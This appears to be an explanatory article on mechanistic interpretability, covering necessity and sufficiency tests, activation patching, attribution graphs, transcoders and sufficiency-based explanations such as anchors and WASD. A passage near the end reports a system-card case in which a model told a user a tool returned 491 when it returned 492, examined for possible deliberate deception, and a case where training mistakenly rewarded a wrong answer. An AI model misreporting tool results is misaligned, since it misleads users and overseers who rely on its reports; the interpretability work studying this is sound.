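# Sufficient and Necessary Explanations of Neural Network Behaviour, and How Attribution Graphs Can Mislead

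## What it means for part of a network to explain an output

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying the computation inside it. The field exists because training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers inside a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers then have to work out which internal parts produce a given output, and they mean different things by "explain". Some look for parts without which the output would change, some look for parts that are enough to guarantee the output, and others score every part for its contribution. These approaches can disagree about the same network on the same input even when every measurement is correct.

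Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a language model predicts "Rome" as the next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use this example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, and note that the model's internal state holds several separate facts at that point: the sentence is in English, the landmark is the Colosseum, and the sentence states where something is. Which of the model's internal parts explain its prediction of "Rome"?

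### The parts of a transformer

Most of today's language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms of a residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

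Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, for instance from "Colosseum" to "in", and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Each neuron outputs one number, its activation. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

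Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also work with features, which are learned directions in a model's activations that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. A component is any internal part that an explanation can name, such as a neuron, a feature, an attention head or a piece of a weight matrix. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that someone proposes is responsible for a behaviour.

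Researchers find out what a component does by interfering with it. Ablation removes its effect, for example by setting its activation to zero or to an average. Patching replaces its activation with a chosen value, often one from a run on another input. In the Colosseum example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one activation with its saved Louvre value, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carried information about the landmark.

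### Necessary, and sufficient in two senses

A component is necessary for an output if removing it, while leaving the rest of the network in place, changes the output. The Louvre experiment tests for necessity in this sense.

Sufficiency is less clear-cut, because the term covers two different experiments. A set of components is *sufficient when kept* if it preserves the output when the researcher ablates or patches everything outside it. The components in the set still compute as usual from whatever inputs they now receive. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) require that when everything outside a circuit C is fixed at values α, the output f_C(x | outside = α) stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output f_G(x).

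A set is *sufficient when forced* if it produces the output when held at fixed values while the input varies. Here the researcher disables nothing outside the set. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, search for small sets of neurons with this property. They alter the prompt, hold the chosen neurons at their assigned values, and measure how often the model still gives the original next token:

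precision = probability that f(altered prompt, with the neurons held) = f(original prompt)

The set counts as sufficient once its precision reaches a threshold, which they put at 0.9.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between the two senses with a hypothetical circuit in a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize", and nothing else matters. If the model is given random words but the neuron is held at its "Nobel Peace" value, the output is "Prize", so the neuron alone is sufficient when forced. If the neuron is instead kept without fixing its value, and everything else, including the head, is replaced with activations from random words, the neuron no longer receives "Nobel". It therefore doesn't activate,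 and the model no longer outputs "Prize". A set that is sufficient when kept must also include the head and both word vectors. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, a cross-section of the circuit is enough to restore a behaviour, but keeping the behaviour takes the whole circuit.

A forced component replaces everything upstream of it. In the extreme case, holding the final residual stream at its value from the Colosseum prompt makes the model output "Rome" for every prompt, but this does not explain how the model reached that answer.

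The disagreement can also go the other way. Suppose one component adds 2 to the logit of "Rome" on the Colosseum prompt, and another adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" whenever the prompt mentions the Louvre. If we keep the first and zero out the second, the Colosseum prompt still gives "Rome". But if we hold the first at its Colosseum value and switch to the Louvre prompt, the output is "Paris", by 3 to 2. The first component is sufficient when kept but not when forced, because forcing it doesn't stop other components from affecting the output.

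Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, lay out four tests for a proposed circuit, which fit these definitions fairly well. Applied to the Colosseum, with the Louvre prompt as the alternative, they look like this:

| Prompt | What the researcher overwrites | Result if the circuit passes | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum | the circuit, with Louvre values | "Rome" is lost | the circuit as a whole is necessary |
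| Louvre | the circuit, with Colosseum values | "Rome" appears | sufficient when forced, for this one change of input |
| Colosseum | everything else, with Louvre values | "Rome" survives | sufficient when kept |
| Louvre | everything else, with Colosseum values | "Rome" does not appear | the rest cannot secure the answer |

Miller and colleagues also give a reason the results in the second and third rows can differ even for a well-chosen circuit. When a researcher restores Colosseum values inside a Louvre run, the restored signal can travel through connections outside the circuit. Overwriting everything else blocks those connections.

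Papers do not use "necessity" and "sufficiency" consistently. Noising means patching corrupted values into a clean run, and denoising means patching clean values into a corrupted run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) follows the common convention that noising tests necessity and denoising tests sufficiency. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) links noising to necessity in its main text but to sufficiency in a figure caption. Checking which experiment researchers ran is therefore safer than relying on whether they call it a test of necessity or sufficiency.

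### Attribution

An attribution is a number assigned to a component for its share in producing an output or another component's activity. "Share" is meant quite literally in the methods that made the idea popular. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compare a run with a reference run and require the contributions C₁ to Cₙ to add up to the difference Δt between the two outputs:

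C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ = Δt

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) imposes the same requirement, which it calls completeness. An attribution graph extends this kind of accounting to the components active on one prompt and the links between them.

An attribution divides a total among the components that contributed to it, whereas necessity and sufficiency concern what would happen if the network were changed. Suppose "Rome" leads "Paris" by 5 logits, of which an attention head contributed 3, a neuron 1.5 and everything else 0.5. If the head is zeroed out and the other contributions stay the same, the lead shrinks to 2 and the model still answers "Rome". The head is therefore not necessary for the answer, even though it is the largest contributor. Yu and colleagues make the general point that high attribution guarantees neither necessity nor sufficiency.

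The two kinds of claim are related, though. Shapley values are a widely used attribution method borrowed from game theory. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues show in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* that an input's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding that input raises the sufficiency of a random set of other inputs. The score combines many sufficiency tests into one number, so it does not show which sets passed.

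### Two gates

Two small networks illustrate the definitions. Each has two components, A and B, which both equal 1. Removing a component means setting it to 0.

Shrikumar and colleagues use the example of an OR gate, a network that computes min(A + B, 1). When A and B are both 1, the output is 1. Removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, so neither is necessary. Each is sufficient, because the output is 1 whenever either is 1. The output falls to 0 only when both are removed.

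The AND gate computes max(A + B − 1, 0), which is also 1 here. Removing either component reduces the output to max(0, 0) = 0, so both are necessary. The pair is sufficient, but neither component is sufficient alone, because with A at 1 the output equals B.

| Gate, with A = B = 1 | Is A necessary? | Is A alone sufficient? | Is the pair sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: min(A + B, 1) | no | yes | yes |
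| AND: max(A + B − 1, 0) | yes | no | yes |

The two senses of sufficiency agree in both gates because A and B have no inputs, so keeping a component has the same effect as forcing it to 1.

Testing one component at a time therefore gives a partial picture in either direction of patching. Removing components one by one exposes both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate. Restoring them one by one in a corrupted run does the reverse. An automated search can also find only one input of a gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows this for a greedy procedure on an AND gate. The procedure restores A, finds no change because B is still corrupted, and discards A as irrelevant while leaving it restored. It then restores B, the output recovers, and it adds only B to the circuit. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) adds another type, the ADDER, whose edges show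 up in both directions of patching. Components that simply add to a total, as in the residual stream, are therefore easier to find.

Most people would want to call A a cause of the output in the OR gate, although removing it changes nothing. An old idea in philosophy, which *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) develops formally, supports this by defining a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. A is a cause because the set containing only A is enough to produce the output and the empty set is not. B is a cause for the same reason. In the AND gate, the sufficient set is the pair, and each member is necessary to it. The definition gives the sensible answer in both gates, but applying it requires a search over sets of components, which takes a lot of computation in a network with millions of them.

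### Compared with what, and the same in what respect?

The gate examples assumed that removing a component means setting it to 0. If removal means setting it to 1 instead, no component of the AND gate is necessary. A researcher makes the same kind of replacement when patching the Colosseum run with activations from "The Trevi Fountain is in". Both prompts have the answer "Rome", so the patches will probably change very little.

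Each contrast picks out different components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the Colosseum prompt. Patching from the Italian version, "Il Colosseo è dentro", locates where the model stores the language of the prompt. Patching from the Louvre prompt locates the parts that deal with the landmark. Patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" locates the components that determine which fact about the landmark the model recalls. Patching does not reveal components that behave identically on both prompts, however much the answer depends on them.

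Ablation without a second prompt also involves a contrast, though a less obvious one. Zero has no special meaning for most activations, and the rest of the network may never have received it in training. Replacing an activation with its average, or with its value from another prompt, keeps the network closer to its normal range. But Miller and colleagues observe that this removes only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. If all the prompts are in English, a component that detects English will seem to do nothing. Makou and colleagues warn that the choice between zero, average and resampled values can change which circuit a search finds for the same model and task.

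Forcing neurons to take chosen values raises the same problem. Yu and colleagues multiply each neuron's highest recorded activation by 6.5, a factor they chose by trial and error. The model may never produce such values in normal operation. Their test therefore shows that the neurons are enough to produce the output at these forced values, but not that they are enough at the values they normally take.

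An explanation also depends on what counts as the same output. One option is to require the same top token. This is often what people care about, but it is all-or-nothing. If ten components each add a little to the lead of "Rome", removing any one may leave the top token unchanged, so all ten look unnecessary. If the lead is very small, removing one of them may change the top token, so that component appears to be all that matters. Another option is to compare probabilities, which change continuously, but the same change in logits can have very different effects on them. Suppose "Rome" and "Paris" are the only candidates, and a component raises the logit of "Rome" by 2 relative to that of "Paris". If the difference goes from −1 to 1, the probability of "Rome" rises from 27 to 73 per cent, but if it goes from 4 to 6, the probability rises only from 98.2 to 99.8 per cent.

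Heimersheim and Nanda mostly trust the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, which roughly tracks the sums in the residual stream. But in a corrupted run the model favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model lowers that answer's logit and looks like an improvement.

Researchers also tend to average their measure over many prompts. This makes it easy to confuse two claims that Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) separate in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*: that an intervention changes behaviour across a set of prompts, and that it would have changed the output on one particular prompt. For example, an attention head can matter a good deal on average across prompts about landmarks but be unnecessary for the output on the Colosseum prompt.

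Whether a set of components counts as explaining an output can depend on the measure used. Yu and colleagues require the same next token, while Hadad and colleagues require an output vector within δ of the original. If a set of components keeps "Rome" in first place but lowers its probability from 90 to 40 per cent, it meets the first standard but fails the second for any reasonably small δ.

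## The case for attribution graphs

A high attribution guarantees neither necessity nor sufficiency, so a graph built from attributions needs some other justification. Its advocates justify it as an attempt to describe the steps between prompt and output, which a test of necessity can leave out. For example, knowing that an attention head is necessary for the output "Rome" doesn't reveal what information the head moves or which later components use it.

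The usual method comes from Anthropic. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the company. They train a more readable network to imitate the model's MLPs, then correct it so that it matches the model exactly on one prompt. They then calculate how much each of its features contributes to every later one and discard the features that barely affect the output.

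### A readable substitute for the MLPs

MLPs are hard to trace through because they are nonlinear. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, rebuilds an activation from a small number of features. This helps describe what the activation contains, but not how an MLP turned its input into its output. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, so the transcoder's features can stand in for the MLP's computation.

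Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer, and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the list of feature activations, and ŷ(ℓ) is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. W_enc holds one encoder vector per feature, which is the direction the feature responds to. W_dec holds each feature's decoder vectors, which the feature adds to each layer's output when it is active. Training minimises the squared error between ŷ(ℓ) and the true MLP output, plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero.

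The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active per token, and its reconstruction error is about 11.5 per cent. Haiku's largest has 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7 per cent. Training transcoders takes considerable compute. For Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, Ameisen and colleagues estimate roughly 210 hours on an H100 chip for the 2-billion-parameter version and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion one.

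Letting features write to many layers shortens the graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from single-layer transcoders contains a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders collapse these into features at layer 1, and the average path from prompt to output falls from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model really does work in several steps, the graph hides them.

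Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matches the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues drew these prompts at random from text resembling the model's training data, and kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. This excludes easy tokens, where agreement would presumably be higher, but also tokens the original gets wrong.

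### The local replacement model

Because a substitute that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to it, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model with two corrections for each prompt they study. At every layer and token position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's estimate. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each position draws from each earlier one) and the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to control its size, keeping both at their values from the original run.

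The local replacement model then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, because the error terms correct for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. A transcoder with random features would match too, though with larger error terms, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it further away.

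The graph has four kinds of node, which *Circuit Tracing* lists as follows:

- output nodes, for the likeliest next tokens (enough to cover 95 per cent of the probability, up to ten)
- feature nodes, one for each active feature at each token position
- embedding nodes, for the initial vectors of the prompt's tokens
- error nodes, for the error terms

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. They mark places where the explanation stops.

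### How an edge gets its number

The edge from a source feature s to a later feature t is the source's activation multiplied by a weight:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The weight adds up every linear route from s to t:

w(s→t) = Σ d(s,ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ→t) · e(t), summed over the layers ℓ from that of s up to, but not including, that of t

In this formula, d(s,ℓ) is the decoder vector that s writes at layer ℓ, and e(t) is the encoder vector of t. The matrix J(ℓ→t) describes how the signal changes between layer ℓ and t. At each layer, the signal either stays in the residual stream unchanged or passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by a fixed matrix and by the frozen attention weight. J is the sum over all such routes, excluding those through other features, because those features have their own edges.

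The weight is a single number because these parts are frozen. If they weren't, a change in s could alter which positions the attention heads attend to, or the number that divides the stream, and the effect on t would no longer be proportional to a(s).

The linearity also explains why a feature's incoming edges account for its activity. Before applying the threshold, feature t computes a pre-activation h(t), the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream. In the local replacement model, that stream is a sum of embeddings, decoder vectors scaled by their features' activations, and error terms, all carried forward by fixed linear maps. The dot product of a vector with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, and each of these is one edge. Therefore:

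h(t) = Σ A(s→t), over all earlier nodes s

Suppose feature t has a threshold of 1. One source has activation 2 and weight 1.5, another has activation 4 and weight 0.5, a third has activation 1 and weight −1, and an error node contributes 0.5. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives edges of 3, 2 and −1, and the error node adds an edge of 0.5. The edges sum to a pre-activation of 4.5, which is above the threshold, so the feature is active at 4.5. (Some transcoders also add a constant bias.) Shrikumar and colleagues imposed the same rule, that contributions must add up to the total, on whole networks, and here it applies at every node. The edges are exact in the local replacement model, whereas methods that estimate effects from gradients are usually approximate.

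### The acronym example

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the method on a prompt that names an invented organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The 18-layer model continues it with the single token "DAG", with 99 per cent probability.

The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word have positive edges to features that promote its first letter in the right place, labelled "say D_", "say _A" and "say _G". These feed into features for "say DA_" and "say DAG", and then into the output. Other features, which respond to being inside an acronym or to an N at the start of one, also raise the score of "DAG". "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by shaping attention patterns, which are held fixed.

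Researchers label and group features using their own judgement. They look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and at the tokens it promotes. For instance, one feature is active on "digital" and "digitize", and another is active on varied tokens that are all followed by "dag". Three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Since only the initial D matters here, the researchers merge them into one group, called a supernode.

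The full graph is more complicated than this account. In the interactive version, the inputs to one "say DAG" feature include "say D_" at 0.068, "say _A" at 0.065, "say DA_" at 0.058 and "say _G" at 0.049, which is largely consistent with the account. An error node contributes 0.040. The input with the largest magnitude is negative, at −0.153, and comes from a feature for the letter n at the start of a word. The paper's simplified diagram omits this input.

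*Circuit Tracing* tests the three-path account in the original model by suppressing groups of features, multiplying each activation by −1. Suppressing the "Group" features reduces the probability of "DAG" from 99 per cent to 1 per cent, and "ADA" becomes the top answer at 85 per cent. The model loses the G but keeps the D and the A, as the account predicts. Suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features also weakens "say DA_", which depends on both.

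The researchers hold attention patterns fixed during the test, so a feature's direct effect on its neighbours follows almost automatically from the same linear weights that produced the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the effects further along as the real test. In this example, the switch to "ADA" is therefore more informative than the drop in "say _G", which is close to guaranteed.

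The suppression is also stronger than removal, because multiplying by −1 pushes the model away from a feature instead of just taking it out. Ameisen and colleagues report that setting features to zero is often too weak to change the output. They also chose, for each group, the range of layers where suppression had the largest effect. Suppressing "say _A" has little effect on the answer at −1 and a visible one at −5, partly because that group contains one feature while "say D_" contains six. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the edges but does not show that each group is necessary.

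### Pruning and scoring a graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's influence on the output along all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, then A² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total is:

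B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the output tokens and keep the top ones until these account for about 80 per cent of the total influence. They then prune the edges between the remaining nodes in the same way, to about 98 per cent. They describe both thresholds as arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep graphs readable.

Two scores measure how much of a graph the features explain. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) restates their definitions in plain terms:

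- The replacement score is the share of path strength that runs from the prompt's tokens to the output entirely through features, without starting at an error node.
- The completeness score is the share of nodes' inputs that come from features or tokens instead of error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output.

Suppose an output gets 80 per cent of its input from one feature and 20 per cent from an error node, and the feature gets half its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The completeness score gives the output node, which is 80 per cent explained, a weight of 1 and the feature, which is 50 per cent explained, a weight of 0.8, so it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.67. The completeness score is higher because, unlike the replacement score, it gives partial credit for a path that ends in an error node.

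On a prompt about how to arrange interviews with patent examiners, cross-layer and single-layer transcoders have nearly the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78), but the replacement score is 0.61 for cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 for single-layer ones. Neither score simply measures how well the features reconstruct activations. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, the set of features that scored highest on both across 300 conversations had a slightly worse reconstruction error than another set (0.167 against 0.162).

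After pruning, discarded nodes count as errors, so completeness falls. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for another invented acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues report that the default settings generally cut the number of nodes about tenfold while reducing the behaviour explained by only 20 per cent. "Behaviour explained" here means completeness, a share of influence within the graph. The researchers did not check whether the model still gave the same answer without the discarded features, so the figure does not test sufficiency in either sense, kept or forced. They call the scores "softer" measures of sufficiency and treat the 50 per cent token agreement as the hard measure. They deliberately don't measure the sufficiency of their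 simplified diagrams, because these often omit dull but necessary features, such as those indicating that a prompt is a maths problem.

### A source of hypotheses

Ameisen and colleagues treat an attribution graph as a source of hypotheses, not as proof. The hypotheses have the form "feature A activates feature B, which makes token X more likely", and they test them by intervening in the original model. This is the strongest form of the case for attribution graphs, and it has three parts.

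One advantage of attribution graphs is that a researcher can compute them for any prompt and any next token. They don't require the second prompt that patching usually needs for contrast, and the researcher doesn't have to guess in advance which components matter. This makes them suitable for exploring behaviour that nobody yet understands.

Attribution graphs also reveal parts that tests of necessity miss. Ameisen and colleagues consider necessity too strict a standard because models often use several mechanisms in parallel. If two features can each activate a third on their own, like the inputs of the OR gate, neither is necessary, but the graph includes an edge from each.

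Finally, the intermediate steps can be surprising and specific enough to test. When Haiku answers "36+59=", the graph shows parallel paths. One works out the final digit from the 6 and the 9, and the others estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model confidently answered 98. The answer stayed about the same size, but its last digit became 8, as 9 + 9 would give. However, suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading too much into such exact matches. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to a wider range of Haiku's behaviour, including multi-step reasoning, planning and hallucination.

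Under this defence, a graph is only as good as the checks that follow it. A researcher who reads a graph without running those checks has described only the local replacement model. Broader tests by Ameisen and colleagues found that this model's responses to perturbations diverge from the original model's over several layers.

### The circuit-tracer library

Until mid-2025 this work needed in-house tools. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that computes a graph from a single prompt, prunes it, displays it for labelling and runs the interventions. It handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open-source tools handled only up to 2 billion. It needs ready-made transcoders, which exist for several open models in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Hanna and colleagues trained most of these transcoders. People who don't program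 can use the library through Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting the insides of models. Yu and colleagues compared WASD with circuit-tracer.

Hanna and colleagues used the library to repeat one of Anthropic's best-known results on a different model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Given "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model outputs "Austin", and the graph contains features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer. The researchers found features for California in a second graph, for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then ran the Dallas prompt again with the Texas features multiplied by −4 and the California features set to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 per cent to 9 per cent, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30 per cent. This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as a step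 towards producing the capital. But values that large may lie outside the model's normal range, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how strongly the Texas features affect the answer in an ordinary run.

Hanna and colleagues name two problems that the library doesn't solve. Researchers still label and group features mostly by hand, and nobody knows how to combine graphs for single prompts into an account of how a model does a whole task. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines Neuronpedia's completeness and replacement scores over only the features that a user has grouped into a subgraph, so they are not comparable with the scores of the same names for a full graph.

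### Use in 2026

Researchers have since extended the method well beyond its original setting. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that take images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to models that generate images. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses graphs that show only how the computation of a model trained to reason differs from that of its base model. The research group OpenMOSS has added readable features for attention, and Neuronpedia can now generate the resulting graphs.

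*DifFRACT* compares attribution graphs with a simpler method for choosing which sets of features to intervene on to override a default colour in one image model. Interventions on sets chosen from the graph succeeded more often than interventions on sets of features that merely tend to be active together. They also destroyed the pictured object less often, though still about a third of the time.

Anthropic has used attribution graphs to investigate a model before release. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a test in which a software tool returned a wrong answer to a maths problem, 492 instead of 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers asked whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose.

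The graph indicated that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question. When it wrote the answer, one mechanism used the tool's result to promote a number ending in 92, but a stronger one used the earlier calculation to promote a number ending in 91. Anthropic concluded that the model misreported the result because it attended to its earlier calculation, not because it intended to deceive.

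That conclusion covers only the token the graph explains. Features for deception and error became active after the model had written 491. An activation oracle, which is a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, also described the response as deceptive at that point. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model recognised the discrepancy only afterwards. The account of this case mentions no suppression test like the one for the acronym, so the two competing mechanisms remain a hypothesis in Ameisen and colleagues' sense.

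The same document uses a graph to study what Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". During training, the model repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 and then wrote 48. The graph traced the 48 back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem, which suggests that the model had memorised the answer. Independent evidence supports this interpretation. Anthropic knew that training had rewarded 48 by mistake, and an activation oracle applied to the problem statement described a familiar geometry question whose "standard answer is 48".

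## The case for sufficient conditions

An attribution graph explains a single run of a model and doesn't guarantee what the output will be if someone rewords the prompt. A sufficiency-based explanation is meant to guarantee that the output stays the same as long as a few named things do. Researchers first developed this idea for a model's inputs. Yu and colleagues have since applied it to the inside of a language model and report much better results than attribution graphs give, though part of the gap comes from how they set up the comparison.

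### Fixing part of the input

Suppose a model takes two whole numbers and outputs 2 if both are zero or less, and 1 otherwise. On the input (3, 2) it outputs 1. Either number alone is enough to explain this, because every pair that begins with 3 or ends with 2 gives 1. The example comes from *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018).

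An abductive explanation is a set of input values that fixes the prediction and contains nothing superfluous. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives the condition compactly. If v is the actual input and κ is the model, a set S of inputs fixes the prediction when

for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v)

S is an abductive explanation if it meets the condition and no smaller set inside it does. Logicians call such a set of conditions a prime implicant.

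The definition uses the actual input's values, so its explanations are local. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) contrasts them with global explanations, which may use any values that guarantee the prediction. "The first number is 7" also guarantees an output of 1, but it can't explain the output on (3, 2), where the first number is 3.

To find an explanation, Ignatiev and colleagues start with every input value fixed and try to free them one at a time. At each step, a solver checks whether any input that matches the remaining fixed values would get a different prediction. If one would, the value they tried to free stays fixed. The solver's check covers all such inputs, so the result is a proof rather than an estimate.

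Explanations proved sufficient in this way tend to be large. On small neural networks with 9 to 32 inputs, the average explanation kept about 60 per cent of the inputs. For networks that tell two handwritten digits apart, it kept about 64 per cent of the 784 pixels and took 53 seconds to find. The order of the search also affected which pixels were kept. A search from top to bottom freed the top of the image and kept the bottom, which was enough to rule out the other digit. Ignatiev and colleagues accept that this explanation, though logically correct, may not help a user see why the network chose that digit.

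### Settling for high probability

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, relax the requirement from every possible input to most inputs of a chosen kind. Their example is a model that classifies "This movie is not bad" as positive. The rule A is that the sentence contains "not" and "bad". They alter the sentence by swapping the other words for random words of the same part of speech, and check how often the model still answers "positive". A rule A is an anchor for the input x if

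A(x) = 1 and P[ f(z) = f(x) ] ≥ τ, for altered inputs z that satisfy A

The first part requires the rule to be true of the original input. The second requires the prediction to stay the same in at least a share τ of the altered inputs, with τ set at 0.95. That share can't be computed exactly for a large model, so the method estimates it by sampling until there is enough confidence that it exceeds τ. Among the rules that pass, the method selects the one with the widest coverage, meaning it applies to the largest share of altered inputs.

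The best argument for anchors is that people can use them to predict a model's answers. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to do this on new inputs and let them say "I don't know". When the model answered questions about a picture, students who had seen one anchor were right in 93 per cent of the predictions they made, compared with 57.5 per cent for students who had seen a score for each word and 61.5 per cent for those who had seen no explanation. The students with anchors attempted only 32 per cent of the questions, against 72 per cent for those with scores, and seem to have known when the explanation didn't apply. On a dataset about people's incomes, though, students did about as well with two sets of scores as with two anchors.

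The guarantee from sampling is much weaker than a proof. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) used a solver to look for counterexamples to anchors for models built from decision trees. They found at least one for more than 99 per cent of the anchors on two datasets, and more than 80 per cent on two others.

One of their models classified a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor was that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classified it as an amphibian. An explanation that holds for every input needed six conditions, including a tail and no legs. An anchor can have a few counterexamples and still reach 95 per cent precision, so most of these anchors may have met that standard. But the precision applies only to the alterations that someone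 chose to sample. Guaranteeing that an anchor holds for the remaining inputs requires a proof, whether over discrete inputs or continuous ranges.

### From words to internal components

WASD carries the same idea over to a model's internals. Yu and colleagues define a predicate as a neuron v paired with a value a, which stands for the constraint that the neuron's activation equals a:

Φᵥ(x) = a

A rule is a set of predicates that must all hold. Applying a rule means overwriting the activations of its neurons with the chosen values. Its precision, as before, is the share of altered prompts, made by deleting or replacing parts of the original, on which the model keeps its original next token. The goal is to find the smallest rule with a precision of at least 0.9.

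An anchor is a condition that the original sentence must meet and that an altered sentence may or may not meet. WASD instead imposes its conditions by overwriting the model's state, and its definition doesn't require the original run to have met them.

The search has five steps:

1. Alter the prompt in many ways and compute an attribution graph for each version with circuit-tracer, the library from Hanna and colleagues.
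2. For each neuron, record its highest activation across the versions and its average contribution to the output token. The candidate predicate holds the neuron at 6.5 times that highest activation.
3. Sort the candidates by average contribution, and measure the precision with nothing held.
4. Go down the list, keeping each predicate that raises the precision and discarding the others, until the precision reaches 0.9.
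5. Try removing each predicate in the rule, and drop it if the precision stays at 0.9 or above.

WASD therefore relies on attribution to guide its search. Computing a graph takes about 38 seconds, and sampling on eight GPUs takes another 44 seconds.

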